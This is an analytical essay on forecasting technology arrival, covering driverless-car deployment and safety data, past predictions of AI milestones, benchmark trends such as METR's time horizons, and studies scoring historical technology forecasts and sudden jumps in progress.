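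The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent study that found a smaller advantage over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The study counted only crashes that an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer than human drivers. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. So the case that these cars injure fewer people is strong, at least on the streets where they drive.

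Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare its fatality rate with that of human drivers, as RAND's calculation would suggest. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that the company passed 300 million driverless miles by late October. That is more than RAND's figure of 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths at all, whoever is to blame. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a man in another car died.

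The service grew slowly and then quickly. Waymo took until early 2023 to complete its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. It had reached 127 million by September 2025, and more than doubled that total in the next nine months. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, its 12th to 14th cities by the count in Compton (2026), *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. A month later it added nearly 250 square miles to the areas it already served, according to Lambert (2026), *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

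Driverless taxis still have not arrived by the test Brooks set in 2018, that their operators should be "actually making money". *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division of Google's parent company that contains Waymo and other ventures took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Nearly 48 per cent of Waymo's miles in California that quarter carried no passenger. Remote assistance per mile was no lower than in the previous quarter, so the helpers' workload grows with the distance driven. The progression from first demonstration to first practical version to profitable business has therefore already taken at least eleven years, counting from Mahan's ride.

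### Cruise, Tesla and the Chinese companies

General Motors' Cruise opened its driverless taxi service to the public in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's engineers had not prepared the car for a person trapped underneath it. The company was also slow to tell regulators about the dragging, and California suspended its permits. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

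In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* said that events had "ultimately validated" the sceptics. Waymo was carrying passengers in Los Angeles at the time and has since expanded to more than a dozen other cities. People who took Cruise's failure as evidence that the technology had failed made the opposite mistake to the executives of 2016. Both groups relied on similar evidence from one company's cars in one city over a short period.

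Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk said in October that there would be 500 cars by the end of the year, and in November that the fleet would double, which meant about 60. Tesla began giving a few rides without the employee in January 2026. Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel, was carrying passengers for free in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco at the end of 2025.

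China's largest operator, Baidu, began charging for rides in driverless cars in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and by October 2025 was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week. Waymo had reached that number in April 2025. The two companies had separate engineers and different regulators, but reached the same scale within six months of each other, which suggests that the timing depended more on the state of the technology than on either company's skill.

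### The most useful published number

California makes companies that test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel report every *disengagement*, meaning each time that person had to take over because of a fault or a danger. The state publishes the results every year. Here are some of them, with the distances rounded:

| Company | Testing in | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2015 | 1,200 |
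| Waymo | 2016 | 5,100 |
| Tesla | 2016 | 3 |
| Cruise | 2017 | 1,250 |
| Waymo | 2018 | 11,000 |

Anyone could have checked Musk's promise of a driverless trip to New York against Tesla's test record. The test cars needed a person to take over every three miles, and the drive is about 2,800 miles long. General Motors promised to launch a driverless service in 2019. When it made that promise, its cars were performing about as well as Google's had in 2015, and Google still had no public driverless service.

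Google's report for 2015 contained a better figure. Its engineers replayed the disengagements in a simulator and found 13 cases in 424,000 miles, or about one every 33,000 miles, in which the car would have hit something if the driver had not taken over. RAND's estimate for human drivers, including crashes they never report, is one every 262,000 miles. Two of the 13 cases involved only traffic cones, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best driverless cars in the world would have crashed about eight times as often as human drivers, on fairly easy Californian streets. Of all the published numbers, this was the closest to the multiplication factor that Fermi's group measured, because it gave the distance from a known threshold and anyone could have tracked it from year to year.

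Miles per disengagement would not have given an exact date for the arrival of driverless cars. The companies decided for themselves which disengagements to count and where to test, and two years of data can mislead. Google's miles per disengagement quadrupled between 2015 and 2016. If its rate of simulated collisions had improved as fast, Google would have matched human drivers by about the middle of 2017, three years before Waymo opened its service. The measure also stopped tracking progress once the cars were good. Waymo's test cars managed about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024, slightly less than in 2018, while its passenger service was growing faster than ever.

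People then began tracking the number of rides, which also misled them. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026. California's regulator counted about 357,000 a week in the state in September 2026. If cars elsewhere are as busy, Bloomberg's fleet estimates imply roughly 600,000 a week nationally, well short of the projection more than six months after its date.

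## AI milestones and the forecasts made for them

Nearly all the executives who set dates for driverless cars chose years that were too early. Forecasts for other AI abilities have been wrong in both directions, some too early and others too late. In the 1950s and 1960s, several founders of the field expected machines to match people within a few decades. Since about 2015, many of the largest errors have involved abilities that experts had expected to take years or decades but that arrived much sooner.

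### Forecasts that came too early

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, write music that critics valued, and discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a 63-year-old problem in algebra, which may count as the theorem Simon predicted.

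Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed the original texts of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, and found that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. One of his examples is Simon's claim in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with general human intelligence. The doubt is fair but not decisive, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better.

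Another famous forecast may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald", which casts doubt on its accuracy.

The statistician I. J. Good is a clearer case, because he kept publishing dates. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science around 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human mind in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 date.

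Good's colleagues were not much more cautious. In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent said longer. Nearly six in ten therefore expected it by 2022, but it had not happened by then.

Nobody in this period had a number like Fermi's multiplication factor to show how far machines were from human ability. Researchers found in the 1970s that methods that worked on simplified problems failed on larger ones. John McCarthy, another founder, came to think that the field lacked ideas more than effort. In 1977 he said it needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that this would take five to 500 years.

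In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the neural networks that were transforming image recognition, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said deep learning would be better at the job within five years, though it might take ten. Programs did match radiologists at spotting some conditions on a scan within a couple of years. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and *Works in Progress* reported that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading images. Hinton had good evidence about that part of the job, but he had forecast a date for the whole job. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

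### Go and protein structure

Go is an Asian board game with far more possible positions than chess, and programs played it badly for decades. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a computer a hundred years to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed it would take ten years and added that he did not like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016.

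Coulom was the better-informed forecaster, but his estimate was about eight years too late. Go programs had been improving steadily, and he had good reason to expect the same pace to continue. DeepMind progressed faster by combining the existing search method with neural networks trained on human games and on games the program played against itself. It also used far more hardware, which an outsider could not have known about beforehand.

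Forecasters had a better measure of progress in predicting protein structure. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have given teams the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published. They score each predicted shape from 0 to 100, where about 90 is as good as a laboratory measurement. For the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 59 on these proteins in 2018. In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached 87 on them and 92 across all proteins. Janet Thornton, a biologist who had worked on the problem for decades, said she had begun to think nobody would solve it in her lifetime.

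The CASP protein-structure contest gave forecasters a key variable and a threshold, as the triple product did for fusion researchers. A forecast that extended the trend in 2016 would have put the threshold decades too late, and one made in 2018 would have had only one jump to go on. Another gain of about 19 points would have brought the score to 78 in 2020, still short of the threshold, but DeepMind gained 28 points.

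### The MATH forecasts

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best language model solved about 7 per cent of them. The researchers extrapolated from the small gains that bigger models had brought and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to reach 40 per cent.

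That summer Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in each of the next four years. Their median forecast was 12.7 per cent for June 2022 and 52 per cent for June 2025. Steinhardt thought the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high. On 29 June 2022, a day before the first question closed, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3 per cent. Minerva had 5.4 × 10¹¹ parameters, less than 10⁻²³ times the extrapolated number.

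Three changes in method account for most of the difference. Google trained the model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it write out its working step by step, and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Taking the most common answer alone raised the score from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent. Hendrycks's extrapolation was arithmetically sound for models trained and tested as they were in early 2021, but it was no longer useful once researchers changed the procedure.

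### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what then happened in AI:

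| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition for secondary-school students, with six very hard problems. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of them and scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold. In 2022, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at no less than 16 per cent.

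These four misses are probably closer to one, because they all came from general progress in language models that was faster than people expected. A forecaster who was wrong about that would have been wrong about everything in the table. The same forecasters overrated some other new technologies. They expected renewable hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

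In July 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points on the olympiad, one short of gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems that students must solve in hours. That result gave forecasters much better evidence than the tournament's participants had when they gave their answers two years earlier. No system had come near that score at the time.

### When researchers expected human-level AI

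Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. They asked some respondents when there would be an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others about machines able to do every *occupation*.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
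| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The first date hardly moved in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in about one year. Between the last two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both systems continued trends that had been visible in public data for some time, so researchers seem to have changed their minds because they could try the products rather than because of the data.

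The gap between the two columns is a more serious problem. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, yet the forecasts for the two differ by about 70 years. Forecasts that change by decades depending on how the question is worded provide very little information about the date.

Grace's respondents did worse on some narrower questions. In 2016 they expected that by about 2050 AI would match the best contestants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by around the middle of the century. AI solved a long-standing problem three years later.

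### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of original, research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. At its release in November 2024, the best models solved under 2 per cent of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest problems for at least several years. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best model scored about 5 per cent. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of Tier 4 and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. The report came 14 months after Tier 4's launch and less than two years after Tao's forecast.

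One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize problems asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

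On the same day, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He made it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the correct formal statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. There is no ordinary paper because, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

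AI had different amounts of human help with these proofs. Torres cites a comparison in *Quanta Magazine* between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So the Riemann proof doesn't show that AI could have found it alone. The surveys asked whether AI could solve such a problem but didn't specify how much human help was allowed. A scorer who requires AI to work alone could use the Navier–Stokes result instead.

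### Scaling laws

A public trend did exist throughout the 2020s. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, trained many language models of different sizes. A language model learns by guessing the next word or part of a word, and its *loss* measures how badly it guesses on average. Kaplan's group found that loss falls smoothly as the computing power used in training grows:

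loss ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), a reduction of about 11 per cent. The rule held over many factors of ten of computing power, and engineers came to rely on it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

The formula predicts a model's loss, but it has no term for whether the model can write a working program or solve an equation. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly once models reached a certain size, partly because steady improvement on each step of a long problem can sharply raise the share of problems solved. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it solves 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, of such problems. At 90 per cent per step it solves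 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it solves 90 per cent.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many abilities appear sudden because of all-or-nothing scoring, and that finer scores rise smoothly. If they are right, forecasters could see an ability coming by tracking partial scores, but they would still have to decide in advance which score matters and what level is enough. OpenAI did forecast GPT-4's results on one coding test this way, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. Scaling laws also assume a fixed recipe, and Minerva's gains on MATH came largely from changing it.

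### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, created a measure that comes closer to a key variable for practical work. The method appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve:

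chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* were 1, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

The number describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that the model has even odds on each task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

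In March 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. METR calculated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A forecaster could have applied both of the original rates to the 20 months in between:

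| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 50 minutes × 7.2 ≈ 6 hours |
| 4 months | 5 | 50 minutes × 32 ≈ 27 hours |

The faster rate gives almost exactly the right answer. That is partly luck, because METR (2026) says its error bars have been about a factor of two in each direction, and METR changed the set of tasks in between. A forecaster in March 2025 also had to choose between six years of data and one. Epoch AI's later analysis of several measures supports choosing the shorter period. It found a clear acceleration in 2024, at about the time of the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

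Other statisticians have tested how much of this depends on METR's assumptions. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for error in the human times, and the doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent. The horizons were more sensitive. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too.

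Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI models than tasks that take people two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easier range between about 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may have come from this unevenness in the scale. Growth since then has been in the harder range.

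### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers that a program can mark. Companies can also train models most easily on such tasks, because they can reward every correct answer. The horizon for other work can be very different. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. It also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

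In November 2026, METR added some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the same month, Epoch AI gave six models pieces of its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them, including the two with the highest benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

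Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broadest criticism. Using figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal tasks, Naam compares the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time with the length its benchmark scores imply. The implied length is 33 times the actual length for OpenAI's models and 41 times for Google's. Naam reconstructed the implied lengths from a general index of benchmark scores, so they are not METR's measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even a much smaller gap could mislead a forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a whole job, as Hinton was misled about radiologists.

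### Trends against experts

The Forecasting Research Institute scored participants in the 2022 tournament against two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answers. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

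This result supports using trends to forecast in general, but not specifically in AI. The comparison covers all 38 questions, and the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. On olympiad gold, the no-change rule would have been as wrong as possible.

In a few more tests, based on METR's time horizon, people who departed from the trend line predicted it less accurately than the line did. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for a jump to about eight hours by then. GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours, slightly above the trend line for a four-month doubling time.

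*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar case. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, extended the trend, adjusted it slightly upwards, and predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. In February a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was measured at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5 to 66, and in March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The comparison is imperfect because the November tasks were new and harder, and a few weeks of the year remain, but the January forecast looks much better than the revision.

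Trends predicted abilities less well when those abilities depended on a change of method. The line for protein structure was nearly flat until DeepMind entered the contest, and the line for MATH implied that a model would need 10³⁵ parameters. METR's line did not point to the Riemann hypothesis, on which mathematicians had worked for more than 160 years. Cotra had noticed in March that agents were already doing work that would take a person weeks, far beyond their measured horizons, on very precisely specified software projects such as writing a compiler. A theorem stated in Lean is also about as precisely specified as a task can be.

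## Which signals predicted arrival

In the few available tests from AI, extending a measured trend predicted better than most people's judgement, but those tests cover only a handful of abilities over a few years. Other researchers have scored hundreds of older forecasts about many technologies, or searched history for sudden jumps in performance. Their results are a better guide to which signs a forecaster can trust, but they include almost no evidence about money or open sub-problems. For those, the only evidence here comes from comparing the cases.

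### How well old forecasts did

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 of the hundred turned out right. The judges gave high marks to business computers and satellite television, and low marks to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosions for mining.

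Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the list. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they put at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is odds of five to one, or a probability of 83 per cent, so Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that they thought everything on the main list was likelier than that.

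About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with under half in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the improvement going.

Albright's judges asked only whether an innovation had appeared by 2000, so one that arrived in 1970 scored the same as one that arrived in 1999. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also scored the date, counting a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for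 a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38 to 39 per cent of these forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did.

This rule is demanding, since it allows a forecast to be off by only 30 percent of its lead time. Groves's forecast of the first atomic bomb passes easily. The MAUD Committee expected a bomb in two and a half years, which allowed an error of nine months, and it missed by about a year and a half. Rémi Coulom's 2014 forecast of ten years for Go allowed any date from 2021 to 2027, but a program beat a top professional in 2016. Wilbur Wright's forecast of fifty years for human flight allowed 1936 to 1966, but the Wrights flew in 1903.

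Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30 per cent rule to forecasts of ten years or more. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000 and covered population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The researchers could check 435 of the 769 forecasts. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

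| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend with figures | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend without figures | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The experts scored 16 per cent, below the 21 per cent that Mullins estimates for random guessing, although Mullins says that every method did better than guessing. The statistical test found too little evidence that the experts did worse than guessing, but that does not mean they did better. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so their score may reflect that report more than experts in general.

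Mullins found no difference in success rate between ten-year forecasts and forecasts of more than twenty years. The technology forecasts in her study succeeded 37 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the long-range forecasts in the study by Fye and colleagues. Both studies came from the same firm and used the same rule, so the choice of documents must matter a great deal.

Both studies also report that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, but this covers only forecasts of events that happened. In Mullins's analysis, that was 236 of 423 forecasts. Many of the other 187 were presumably too early or wrong altogether. Expert forecasts erred in both directions. Only 19 of the 58 she analysed had come true, and those events happened on average six years sooner than the experts had said.

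Kott and Perconti's own study has the best results. They asked ten senior US Army scientists to score 81 forecasts about the military technology of 2020, taken from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

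| Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 innovations, listed in 1967 | It happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Technology forecasts that named a year | It happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| 435 forecasts on many subjects, ten years or more ahead | The same | 35% |
| 81 forecasts about military technology in 2020 | It existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% on average |

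Much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent comes from what counted as a correct forecast. Kott and Perconti accepted a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental use in any country, at any time up to 2020. They did not ask whether any army had adopted the technology in quantity, because that depends on politics. They also dropped conditions such as "if research goes well" from the forecasts, and did not count technologies the forecasters had failed to foresee.

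Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, concludes in his review for Open Philanthropy that it is difficult to learn much of value from exercises like these. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and they had little reason to try hard when nobody planned to check their accuracy. The difficulty of the forecasts is also hard to judge, and anyone can score well with easy ones, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion. He is not convinced by the comparisons with random guessing in Mullins's study or in the one by Fye and colleagues.

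These are good reasons to distrust the percentages, but they matter less for comparisons within a study, where the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. Three of the four studies found forecasts about computing or information technology more accurate than the rest, and two found that measured trends predicted dates better than experts did. These may be the same finding, because trends in computing have been unusually well measured.

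### Sudden jumps

Trends are a poor guide if technology often leaps ahead of them. AI Impacts, a research group interested in whether AI will do so, looked for past leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The investigation measures a leap by how many years ahead of the trend it came. For example, if a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, it would have taken 100 years from then to reach 800. A new machine that reaches 800 today is therefore 95 years early.

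*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends (37 by another count) and identifies ten events that were clearly more than a century ahead of the previous trend: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such jump. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to jump, so the rate among all trends is probably lower.

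Several of these jumps happened when a steadily improving machine passed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The first missile to cross an ocean had to bring a huge jump in speed, because an unpowered missile must be travelling at roughly 7,000 knots to get that far. Grace argues that someone who compared the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes could have forecast this jump.

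There was no such warning before high-temperature superconductors. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, and physicists understood the leading theory to rule this out at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 a new material superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

In other cases, people could have built the technology earlier. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. It ran at a loss, and nobody built a larger ship for some forty years. Grace suggests that the Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air, may also have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. After the first Atlantic cable failed in 1858, it took eight years to get another one working,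 mostly for lack of support. Cyrus Field, who led all the attempts, kept raising money.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 had made a big jump at some point and guessed that about four of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives a rate of 8 to 24 per cent. He relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement.

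One reader objected that the exercise was nearly useless because anyone with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can show that a development was "continuous". The reader thought it better to ask whether the development surprised the people who had to make decisions. For nuclear weapons, the result depends on the variable. By energy released per unit of weight, they were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives, but by cost, AI Impacts could not show that they were ahead at all. The choice of variable can also exaggerate a jump. The first Atlantic cable was far faster than a ship for a short message but slower for one of more than about 1,400 words.

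Sempere replied that he had not looked for smooth trends. He counted radar as a jump even though it went through several versions in the Second World War. For forecasting, though, the objection holds unless somebody named the variable before the event. Fermi's group did this with the multiplication factor, but Kokotajlo chose his comparison of engines with birds in hindsight.

### What arrivals have in common

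Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts study, describes four patterns in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022). He says the first version of a major technology is almost always of little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic, for example, was slower than a fast sailing ship. Progress then speeds up, and it was often already speeding up before the first version arrived. Before penicillin, doctors already had a drug for syphilis so much better than its predecessors that people called it the "magic bullet". Experts also disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds, and few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. Korzekwa thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of these patterns is mostly wrong.

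The patterns describe technologies that arrived, most of which were found in a search for sudden jumps. A forecaster also needs to know how often the same patterns precede a stall. Experts were also divided about molecular manufacturing, for example, which stalled. Korzekwa's observation that researchers usually agreed on the outline of the problem and "mostly knew what they didn't know" is more useful. Much the same was true of NASA's engineers in 1961, but not of the fusion planners in 1976.

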